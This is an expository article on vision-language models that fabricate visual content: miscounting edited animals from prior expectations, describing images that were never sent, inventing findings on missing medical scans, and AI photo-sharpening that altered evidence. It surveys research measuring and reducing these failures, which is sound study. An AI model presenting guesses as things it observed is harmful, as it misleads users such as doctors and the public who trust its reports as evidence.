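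Results also varied by type of subject. Models got 20% of the altered insects and other bugs right and gave the usual number for 73% of them. For buildings, the figures were 82% and 9%. A weaker expectation could explain the better results for buildings, since real houses vary in their number of chimneys while healthy insects all have six legs. Legs are also harder to count because they are thin and there are more of them. Across all subjects, accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

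Larger models did better in most of the open-weight families but worse in Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues had found that larger models gave more expected answers in two older families. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of expected answers rose from 53% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 68% for the 72-billion-parameter one. So larger models are not consistently more or less likely to answer from expectation.

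### Warnings and longer reasoning

One objection is that the question "How many legs does this parrot have?" is ambiguous. It is about a parrot, and a sensible person who saw a photograph of one with four legs might conclude that someone had edited the image. On this view, a model that answers "two" is right about the bird.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by telling models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the edited pictures rose to just 53.8%. Vo and colleagues got even smaller gains, 1.9 points from telling models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and 2.7 points from asking them to check their answers. Most of the error therefore has some cause other than ambiguity.

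In the main CounterCount test, the models answered without first reasoning in text. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning on for four models, a small and a large one from each of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. The gain was again modest, as the table of average changes on edited pictures shows.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
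| Reasoning switched on | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Everything blurred except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |

Reasoning helped by 4.6 points when the four models had to supply their own number. These figures come from a single run with random sampling, so the results for individual models could change in a repeat run. They are also weak evidence about much larger models trained to reason at length.

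Vo and colleagues tested such models and found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, since models may reason longer about harder pictures. It is clearer that models often didn't use the reasoning and tools available to them. On 36% of the questions, o3 produced no reasoning. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge the picture used its tools on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 23.2% without tools. A model may not examine a picture closely if recognising the subject already suggests an answer.

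### Worked examples

Solved examples help some models much more than a warning does. Vo and colleagues showed models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one before asking about a third animal. They write that such examples don't help, but in their own results GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 25%. It reached 61% when they also described the labels as verified and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

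With the same examples, stronger labels and hint, o4-mini gave the usual answer 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy at counting legs rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Nearly four fifths of its answers were now other wrong numbers, so the expectation can't have been the only problem for this model.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, used examples to separate these two problems. If a model can't count legs, a few examples shouldn't teach it to, but if it can count them and answers from expectation instead, examples might be enough to correct it. The researchers gave models up to 32 solved examples, balanced where possible between the different answers and between normal and edited pictures. The five tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape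 of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another.

| Change with 16 examples | Edited pictures | Normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B, all five tasks | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, counting only | +29.4 points | −6.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, all five tasks | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting only | +32.6 points | −7.0 points |

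The models improved less on normal pictures than on edited ones, which suggests that the examples did more than teach them how to format their answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger models already had the necessary visual skills. Models with roughly 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points on normal and edited pictures combined. The smallest Qwen3-VL models gained less.

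The examples also gave the models information about the test, because a model that sees several altered animals has good reason to expect more. Suppose a model counts a bird's legs correctly 85% of the time, whether there are two or three. A count of three then has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 in favour of three legs, which is too weak to overcome a prior of 99 to 1 for two. The model always answers "two", and scores 100% on normal birds and 0% on edited ones. If the examples bring the prior down to even odds, the model follows its count and scores 85% on both. This would explain why counting got worse on normal pictures. The large model probably sees colour and shape more reliably, and its accuracy on normal pictures rose by 2.3 points for colour and 0.2 points for shape.

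If that is right, examples correct a prior that didn't suit the test, and they could do harm elsewhere. A model sorting ordinary wildlife photographs would become less accurate if it were given examples in which half of the animals had the wrong number of legs.

Examples did little where counting itself was unreliable. The gains shrank for animals with four or five legs. On pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no expectation about animals could interfere, examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others.

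### Evidence that models take in more than they report

Alzahrani and colleagues looked for internal signs that models had detected the parts they failed to count. As a model produces each word, a mechanism called attention sets how much it draws on each earlier token, including the image tokens. The tokens covering the edited part received more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones, 35% more in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% more in Gemma-3-4B. On its own, this is weak evidence, since a large, distinct part could both attract attention and be easy to count.

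The researchers then artificially raised the attention on the edited part of the picture. Attention is proportional to e raised to a token's score, so adding log α to the score multiplies that token's share by α before the shares are rescaled to total 1. If the edited part has 10% of the attention and α is 3, its new share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Across 14 open-weight models, this raised accuracy on edited pictures by an average of 3.3 points and reduced usual answers by 4.0 points. The change added no information about the picture, so the models must already have had some evidence that they weren't using. But the gain is small, even though the researchers marked by hand the area each model should attend to and reported the best of 12 settings for each model.

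Wang and colleagues found a larger effect by blocking some of the image information. They matched each image token to the words it most resembles. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, some tokens correspond to "peacock" and others to "leg". After 16 examples, models paid less attention to the peacock tokens and more to the leg tokens. Blocking tokens like the peacock ones, without any examples, raised counting accuracy across normal and edited pictures combined from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B and by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less. This is better evidence than the attention figures, because the researchers changed what the model could use and the answers improved.

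Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision, which uses the same encoder, answered "four" for 99% of the same pictures and was right half of the time. The information seems to reach the language model and go unused. The result is weaker evidence because the language model in this system is very small, at half a billion parameters. The five-legged animals also probably came from an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of legs.

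### Whether the bias starts in vision or in language

Vo and colleagues blame the language model, which they say overrides what the encoder has detected. Alzahrani and colleagues infer that the knowledge behind the error must come from the vision side. When they replaced the subject's name in each question with a general word, such as "this animal" for "this parrot", accuracy and the share of usual answers barely changed.

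That inference goes too far. The test shows that the model doesn't need the word "parrot" in the question, but the image tokens can supply it, as the peacock tokens did in the Princeton study. The language model could then recall that parrots have two legs, just as it would from text. Blurring everything except the parts to count improved the results, which fits this account because blurring makes the subject harder to recognise. But it also singled out those parts, which could explain the improvement too.

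The evidence seems to best fit a two-stage process in which the encoder recognises the subject and the language model supplies the usual number. If so, contrastive decoding may miss much of the problem, just as it can when a visible kitchen suggests a sink. The dice grids in VLMBias are harder to explain this way, because the expected number came from neighbouring cells rather than general knowledge. In that case, the encoder may have blurred the odd cell into its surroundings.

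Other overrides begin with words. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. With few objects, models often corrected the number. With more objects, they increasingly accepted the false one. Bayes' rule would predict this, because a picture of three flowers is strong evidence against four, whereas a model that counts imprecisely can hardly tell thirteen from fourteen. In three models, the researchers found a small set of attention heads that helped copy the number from the prompt. Disabling them reduced the error by at least 40% without further training. There is no reason to expect this to help with the three-legged peacock, where the prompt contains no false number to copy.

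Some of the same researchers had earlier created Visual CounterFact (2025), which also uses images edited to contradict a model's general knowledge. Wang and colleagues count it among the tests that show models relying on expectations but lack the controls needed to study the effect of examples. Their own design adds abstract pictures with no usual answer, which help distinguish a strong expectation from a weak visual skill.

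### The strongest models in late 2026

Without reasoning, the newest commercial models in CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse on edited pictures than the best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%. GPT-5, with reasoning, scored 31% on VLMBias in 2025. It got 85% of the altered chessboards right but only 5% of the altered animals, so progress on one type of picture didn't carry over to another.

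For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong, then built variants of it. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

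Scores are far lower on questions selected for difficulty. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed those that were already easy for models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, solving 65.6% when one correct answer in three tries was enough. It also scored highest on counting, at 27.5%. Because of the selection, these figures don't show how often the model fails on everyday pictures, but they do show that counting remains a weakness even when nothing in the picture is unusual.

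Neither test pairs normal pictures with edited ones, so neither can show how many of the remaining errors are overrides. A model may miscount mugs because it expected steam above every cup, or just because it missed one. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failed answers to questions about everyday scenes. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, such as size or direction. In 41%, it failed to infer something the picture didn't show, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. Another 5% were errors of logic.

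## What makes a report a fabrication

A report is a fabrication when it presents specific content as observed although the input does not determine it. "There is a sink" is a fabrication when a model writes it about photograph (b), because the frame ends before the place where a sink would be. The sentence will be right in four out of five ordinary kitchens, but it still misleads a reader who takes it as a description of the photograph.

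Here, "determine" means that the content depends on the input, so that a different picture would have led to a different report. It can't mean "guarantee", since no picture guarantees what is in a scene. The masking test can check for this dependence. In (a), covering the visible half of the sink would weaken the claim. In (b) there is nothing to cover, and in (c) covering the bare worktop would strengthen the claim. The same sentence is therefore a fabrication in (b) and (c) but not in (a). A prior override, such as "two legs" for a three-legged peacock, is also a fabrication if the model presents the number as a count.

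The other condition is that the report presents a guess as an observation. "The photo shows a sink" does this, and so does a bare "yes" when a user asks whether a sink is visible. "There is probably a sink just outside the frame" makes the same guess, but it is an ordinary inference because it doesn't present the sink as observed.

### Errors, lies and confabulation

| | Example | Content depends on the image | Presented as observed | Speaker believes it false |
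|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Calling a white tray a basin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marked inference | "Probably a sink outside the frame" | No | No | No |
| Lie | A seller who knows there is no sink says the photo shows one | Not required | Usually | Yes |
| Confabulation | A patient describes a tie he can't see | No | Yes | No |
| Fabrication | Reporting a sink in (b) as visible | No | Yes | Not required |

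A sharper photograph may well correct an honest error, because the error came from misreading the pixels. The sink in (b) is not in the frame, so a sharper photograph would not show it.

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a common definition from Bernard Williams, in which a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. People dispute whether a language model believes anything. The definition of fabrication avoids this dispute, because a tester can establish what an answer depends on and how it is worded without settling what the model believes.

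Fabrication by AI most closely resembles confabulation in humans. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. When asked how long he has been married, Henry says four months, but he has been married for 30 years. When asked how he can then have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He is sincere both times, and fills the gap in his memory with whatever is plausible given the little he knows. His second answer shows how one invention can lead to another, much as a model that has already mentioned a sink in a caption becomes more likely to mention washing-up.

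### Blind patients who report seeing

A person with Anton's syndrome is blind because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but insists that they can see and describes things that aren't there. The eyes themselves still work, and the pupils still react to light.

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects after a stroke but maintained that she could see them. When someone asked her about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. At meals she felt for the cutlery on her tray, and she accepted help while denying that she needed it. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who looked at a pair of scissors and said he saw a white coat. On another occasion he misidentified a watch and insisted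 he was right when staff corrected him. He could recognise objects by touch, and he knew his name, the hospital and the month. Other conditions may have contributed in both cases, since the woman had mild dementia and the man's doctors couldn't rule out delirium.

Ferreira and colleagues contrast such confident descriptions with "deliberate fabrication". In the sense used here, a fabrication needn't be deliberate. The white coat counts as one because it was specific, the patient presented it as something he saw, and nothing suggests that it came from the scissors.

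Most people blinded by damage to the visual cortex know that they are blind, according to *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, so blindness alone doesn't produce these reports. Current theories, as Ferreira and colleagues summarise them, suppose that to know they are blind, people must compare how well they expect to see with how well they actually see. On this view, a patient with Anton syndrome has lost both vision and the check that would have revealed its loss. A vision-language model of the usual design has no such check.

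People who confabulate about their past don't fill every gap in their memory. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites studies in which such patients, asked what they had done on 13 March 1985, said they didn't know, as anybody would. The authors take this as evidence against the old idea that confabulation is an attempt to hide gaps in memory. Models also fill some gaps and not others, and the wording of a user's question has a large effect on whether they fill a gap or acknowledge it.

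### Answers about pictures nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images without supplying any images. A mirage is a confident description of an image that was never supplied. The test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories. One question is "What is the license plate number shown?" The researchers had another model, GPT-5, read each answer, and they counted the answer as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

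All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies behind these three models have since released newer ones, so these rates may not hold for current models.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a crowd and gave the licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas. Three letters and four digits can be combined in about 176 million ways, so nothing in the question could have made that plate likely. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each gave textbook details of what the slide showed.

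Asking for the number on a plate implies that there is a picture of one, which explains some of the models' behaviour, but a model could still answer that no picture has arrived. Asadi and colleagues found that the same companies' chat apps said so more often than the versions that software developers use. When they added the line "Number of attachments: 1", the chat apps gave mirages at rates similar to those of the developer versions. That line is false, but it resembles what software might send when an upload fails partway.

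### Why the invented scans show disease

To study medical mirages, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a scan and give a final diagnosis, but attached no image. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal", refusals and answers that noted the missing image were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

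Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, propose an explanation. Training never shows a model what to do when the image is missing, so the model may answer as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = sum over possible images of P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

People collect and publish medical images because they show something notable. Suppose half of the mole photographs in a model's training data show melanoma, compared with 2% of the moles that people photograph at home. A model that follows the formula would report melanoma in half of its runs, 25 times too often, because its prior is wrong and no evidence corrects it.

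Ahmed and colleagues simplify the sum further and say that the model fills in the single most likely image. Gemini gave a range of diagnoses across its 200 runs, which fits the full sum better. The experiment tested only one model, and the prompt's request for a "final diagnosis" may itself have suggested that something was wrong.

### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed. On average, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests near the top.

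Those percentages overstate how much the models could work out from the text, because they include lucky guesses. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing is right half the time. If a model scored 70% with images, guessing alone would match 71% of that accuracy. The published counts for GPT-5.1 on three multiple-choice tests make it possible to correct for this by subtracting the chance score from the accuracies with and without images before dividing.

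| Test | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy, chance 20%) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine, chance 20%) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects, chance 25%) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |

So about half of GPT-5.1's improvement over guessing didn't require the images. Some of that is legitimate, since medical questions often include a description of the patient, which is also evidence. But if a model supports its answer by describing a shadow on a scan it never received, it has fabricated the shadow, even if the answer was a sensible inference from the patient's symptoms.

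The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. When given the images, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, which is below chance. A model that ignored the images and always gave the same answer to the same words would score zero, because the filter had removed every question it got right. The below-chance score suggests that GPT-5.1 often gave the same answer with the image as without it, though the remaining questions may also be unusually hard.

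In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, some of which were indistinguishable from the real ones.

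The model had studied 100,000 examples of how this test's questions and wrong options are worded, which the radiologists hadn't, so this doesn't mean that it could diagnose anyone. The result shows that many of the answers can be worked out from the test's wording, and that neither a high score nor a convincing explanation is good evidence that a model has used an image.

### Pretending to see and being told to guess

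GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests in the table when the researchers told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this warning in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The drop in accuracy is odd because the available information was the same in both cases.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model guesses, it reasons cautiously from what the question states, but when it behaves as if there were an image, it also uses patterns it has learned from similar tests but wouldn't cite as reasons. Mentioning a test's name was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which supports this explanation.

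Describing an imaginary picture may also help a model draw on its training, just as painting in the missing part of an object helped CLIP identify it. An invented X-ray might turn a vague association between symptoms and a disease into something the model can reason from. This explanation is speculative, and the comparison covered only one model and one wording of the instruction to guess. A model that has been told its evidence is missing might also put less effort into its answer.

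If the result holds more widely, a developer who trains a model by rewarding only correct answers would be rewarding it for pretending to see.

### Whether a correct mirage is still a fabrication

Suppose a model describes pneumonia on an X-ray that failed to upload, and the patient does have pneumonia. In ordinary speech, a fabrication is false, and many definitions of confabulation also require falsehood. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* quotes several, including a 1961 definition of confabulation as a "false verbal statement about facts". On this view, the model made a lucky guess, or perhaps a good one. A doctor who compared the report with the real X-ray would find nothing to correct, and a patient who got the right treatment would have no complaint.

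The same paper rejects the requirement because the same process can produce a true account at one time and a false one at another. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) argues that confabulation differs from memory in its causal history. A genuine memory would have been different if the past had been different, whereas a confabulation lacks this dependence even if it happens to be accurate. By that standard, the report of pneumonia is a fabrication, because the model would have written the same words about a healthy patient.

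This second view seems stronger because it considers how the report affects a reader who trusts it. Suppose that 30% of patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, and that a finding of pneumonia on a real X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 10. A doctor who reads the mirage as a real finding multiplies odds of 3 to 7 by 10 to get 30 to 7, or 81%. The probability is still 30%, since the report is equally likely whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The doctor makes this mistake with every patient whose X-ray failed to upload, including those who turn out to have pneumonia.

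If fabrication depends on how a model produced its answer, nobody can identify a fabrication from a single sentence. A model might ignore a clear photograph of a sink and report a sink because the caption so far mentions a kitchen. The sentence is true and the photograph confirms it, but the model would have written the same thing if the worktop had been bare. Detecting this requires changing the picture or looking inside the model.

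### Two ways of answering without looking

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for signs that they were ignoring an image they had received. They asked each question with and without the image. If the two answers agreed and used very similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image "genuine". They also rephrased each question four times, because small changes in wording sometimes switched a model from one behaviour to the other. This gave them pairs of answers about the same image that had different labels but were otherwise very similar.

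They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from a model's internal activity. On X-rays and other scans from a test called VQA-RAD, the classifiers were right 75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a much larger Qwen3 model, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right about 60% of the time. One that used the difference in activity with and without the image was right at least 96% of the time, but the researchers had defined the labels by how much the answers changed when they removed the image, which makes that figure less impressive.

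Classification was easier on VQA-RAD than on the other tests, and Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that this is because mirages come in two kinds:

- **Textual bias.** The wording makes one answer likely, and the model gives it without using anything visual.
- **Spurious image.** The wording doesn't favour an answer, so the model builds up false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it.

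To measure how much the wording helps, they compared the probability a model gives the right answer after reading the question with the probability it gives after reading only "What is the answer?" The logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second averaged 1.20 for MMMU-Pro, 0.30 for MedXpertQA and −0.41 for VQA-RAD. On average, the VQA-RAD questions therefore made the right answer less likely, yet the model still gave mirages. Another model judged that 98% of these mirages answered questions that were impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

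The researchers call the division a hypothesis, and it is still some way from established. A model that answers "yes" to "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" may just tend to say yes, which needs no internal picture. The researchers also trained separate classifiers on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't. One would expect this to improve accuracy if each group had its own mechanism, but it didn't.

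Two of the explanations that Maddula and colleagues list for Anton's syndrome divide in the same way. In one, the speech areas no longer receive visual information but produce an answer anyway. In the other, surviving parts of the visual system produce false imagery, which the patient then describes. Researchers therefore faced the same ambiguity with people, because a confident description of a tie fits either explanation. This similarity doesn't show that models and patients fail for the same reasons.

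The distinction matters because the two kinds call for different remedies. Ahmed and colleagues show how little ordinary training does to discourage textual bias. A model that learns to ignore images completely, and makes the best use of the text, pays a penalty of

loss without images − loss with images = I(A; V | Q)

The term on the right is the information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. For a yes-or-no question that the image settles, the penalty is 0.50 if the wording makes the right answer 80% likely, but only 0.06 if it makes it 99% likely. Developers can raise the penalty by removing or rewriting questions that give away their answers. That can't help with a question such as "Where is the colon most prominent from this view?", which contains no clue to remove. When shown a plain black image, a stock version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that the colon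 was most prominent in the upper right.

For spurious images, Ben-Levi and colleagues think developers will have to change the model's internal representations. Ahmed and colleagues took the more direct approach of training models to decline unless they were shown the right image. They paired each question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. Across ten models, the share of cases without the right image that produced mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

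The missing and mismatched images seem to have been essential to the training. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, further training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%, and adding practice at refusing unanswerable questions about valid images left it at 77%. But the model trained with missing and mismatched images still gave mirages 24% of the time when shown the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. It also refused to answer questions about 15% of valid images, up from 3%. People who checked a sample of the answers found that the automatic judge overestimated mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

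Another approach checks the model's answers before users see them, without changing the model. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a separate image encoder to measure how well the question matched the image. Fourteen models had mirage rates of 57% to 75%, and the best version of the check reduced this to 6.4%. The check doesn't depend on the kind of mirage, but it can't detect when a model ignores a suitable image.

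### Photographs that AI has sharpened

Software that sharpens photographs can also fabricate, even though it produces a picture instead of a sentence. People normally assume a photograph shows what was in front of the camera, so everything in the picture is presented as observed unless someone labels it as altered.

Blur destroys information because many sharp pictures produce the same blurred one. If a camera averages two neighbouring pixels and records 50, the originals might have been 20 and 80, 80 and 20, or 50 and 50. Older sharpening tools don't try to choose between them. They exaggerate whatever contrast remains, using a formula such as

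new pixel = old pixel + k × (old pixel − average of its neighbours)

where k sets the strength. The same formula applies to a guitar and a face, and an illegible word stays illegible.

A generative tool has learned from large numbers of photographs what sharp pictures usually look like. Given a blurred picture, it produces a sharp one that is plausible and roughly consistent with the blur. Suppose a smudge on a guitar has a 60% chance of being one logo and a 40% chance of being another. Blending the two would keep the average error low but look like another smudge. To look sharp, the output has to contain one logo or the other, and nothing in it shows that the choice was nearly even. Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction requires the tool to fill in even more, since it replaces each original pixel with 16 new ones.

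In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a picture that appears to show this. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that relays reporting by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, describes the case. Officers had recovered a bass guitar more than three years after it was stolen from a music shop, and the caption described it as a Fender worth $4,299. But the bass in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters mocked the police, and one said the bass was worth only $600. The shop's manager told RNZ that it really was a Fender, and that police had said it looked "too blurry" in the original photograph. The police deleted the post, called the photograph "genuine", and said a staff member had broken their rules by using AI to improve its focus.

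RNZ asked for the original photograph, but the police had not said how much of it had changed or which tool they used. If the account is right, the blurred photograph showed a bass and perhaps that it had a logo, but not which logo. Squier may have been a reasonable guess, since cheap guitars are common. The staff member wasn't lying and the caption was correct, but commenters believed the picture instead, presumably because they thought the camera had recorded the logo.

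If the image had been too blurry to show the brand, reporting a Fender logo would have been just as much a fabrication, even if it happened to be correct, although probably no one would have noticed.

The consequences could be much worse with a face or a number plate. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that a sheriff in North Carolina stopped using AI to enhance suspects' photographs that same month, after his department withdrew an altered picture connected with a break-in. If a tool fills in a blurred face with plausible features, the public may look for someone who doesn't exist, or recognise someone who wasn't there. Even a small edit can replace more than the user intended. *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (The Star, 2025) reports that in 2025 an officer in Westbrook, Maine,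 asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, and the department then posted an AI-generated picture of the evidence.

### Scanners that changed digits

Machines could put false details into documents before generative AI existed. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox office scanners were changing numbers. In a scanned building plan, three rooms of different sizes were labeled with the same floor area, and in other scans a 6 could become an 8.

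The scanner's compression method caused the error. To save space, the scanner stored one copy of small patches of the page that looked alike and reused it for the others. When the matching was too loose, a stored 8 could replace a 6. Xerox later issued a software update to correct the fault.

The scanners copied the false digits from elsewhere on the same page, whereas the Squier logo presumably came from what the tool had learned about other guitars. The scanners also had legible digits to work from, so their mistake was closer to an ordinary error than to a fabrication. If the page had been too faint to distinguish a 6 from an 8, a crisp 8 would have been a fabrication by the same standard as the logo. Someone reading the finished scan couldn't have told whether the original digit was legible. Ordinary compression blurs small print, so readers can see that they should check the original,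 but these scanners produced wrong numbers that were sharp.

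## How other reporters separate what they saw from what they concluded

As with those scans, readers of a written report may not be able to tell how much its author could make out if it states observations and conclusions in the same way. Radiologists, court witnesses and intelligence analysts follow rules meant to prevent this, and some languages mark the distinction in their grammar. People who write captions for AI training data have had less consistent instructions.

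### Findings and impression in radiology

A radiologist's report usually has one section for findings and another, the impression, for what the radiologist concludes from them. The findings might describe a hazy patch in the lower right lung, and the impression might call it probable pneumonia. According to Anesthesia Coding Alert's *Guideline Help*, an older guide for billing staff, the American College of Radiology expects a formal report to give the findings and any limitations of the scan in the body, and the conclusion or diagnosis in the impression.

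Radiologists use clinical context to interpret scans. According to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), a clear clinical question and some background can help a radiologist read a complex case better and offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list. The ideal report gives an opinion or explains why the scan can't support one, and suggests other tests if necessary.

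The doctor who ordered the scan already knows that the patient has a fever, and has often told the radiologist. The radiologist's impression of pneumonia may rest partly on that fever, so a doctor who treats the impression as wholly new evidence counts the fever twice. The findings help the doctor judge what the scan itself added. But they also involve inference, because recognising a hazy patch takes training, and a radiologist who knows about the fever may be more likely to report a faint one.

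### Personal knowledge and opinion in court

Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence that they have personal knowledge of it. Rule 701, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VII. Opinions and Expert Testimony* (2011), also lets such a witness give an opinion if it is rationally based on what they perceived, helps the court understand the testimony or decide a disputed fact, and does not depend on an expert's specialised knowledge. Expert testimony has to pass stricter tests, and lawyers must disclose more about it before the trial, so they have a motive to present an expert's conclusion as an ordinary opinion.

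A witness can therefore say that a driver seemed drunk, but can't diagnose the driver's liver disease. Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 701 Commentary* says the state replaced a test of "strict necessity" with one of helpfulness, and that a court may make witnesses state the facts behind an opinion. The official note to the federal rule says the rule aims to give the judge or jury "an accurate reproduction" of events. A witness who could mention only slurred vowels and uneven steps might describe the scene less accurately than one who said "drunk", much as descriptions limited to facial cues made it hard to name a speaker's emotion.

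The rule works without a definition of inference. *Rule 701 Texas Rules of Evidence* records that drafters deleted the word "inference" from the Texas version in 2015, because "opinion" covers it and courts had not based decisions on any difference between the two. Judges can ask what an opinion is based on without settling Hanson and Fodor's dispute. But Osentoski, in *Out of Bounds*, describes a long split among federal appeals courts over whether Rule 701 admits opinions not based on first-hand perception, such as a police officer's translation of drug dealers' coded conversations. Osentoski argues that it should not.

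### Information, assumptions and judgements in intelligence

The National Intelligence University traces the rules for US intelligence analysts to the September 11 attacks and to a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence terms without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

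Analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and from their judgements, the conclusions they draw from both. If an argument depends on an assumption, or uses one to fill an important gap in the information, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They must also express likelihood using a fixed list of terms, in which "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%.

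In these terms, a sink is very likely in photograph (a), at 92%, and has almost no chance in (c), at 2%. In (b), at 80%, it is on the boundary between "likely" and "very likely". But a reader told only "very likely" can't tell whether anyone saw part of a sink. The directive separates the basis of a judgement from its likelihood, and forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. For (b), an analyst could write that a sink is likely, then explain that this assumes an ordinary kitchen because the photograph doesn't show where the sink would be. The analyst could add that a sink would be unlikely if the kitchen were halfway through a renovation.

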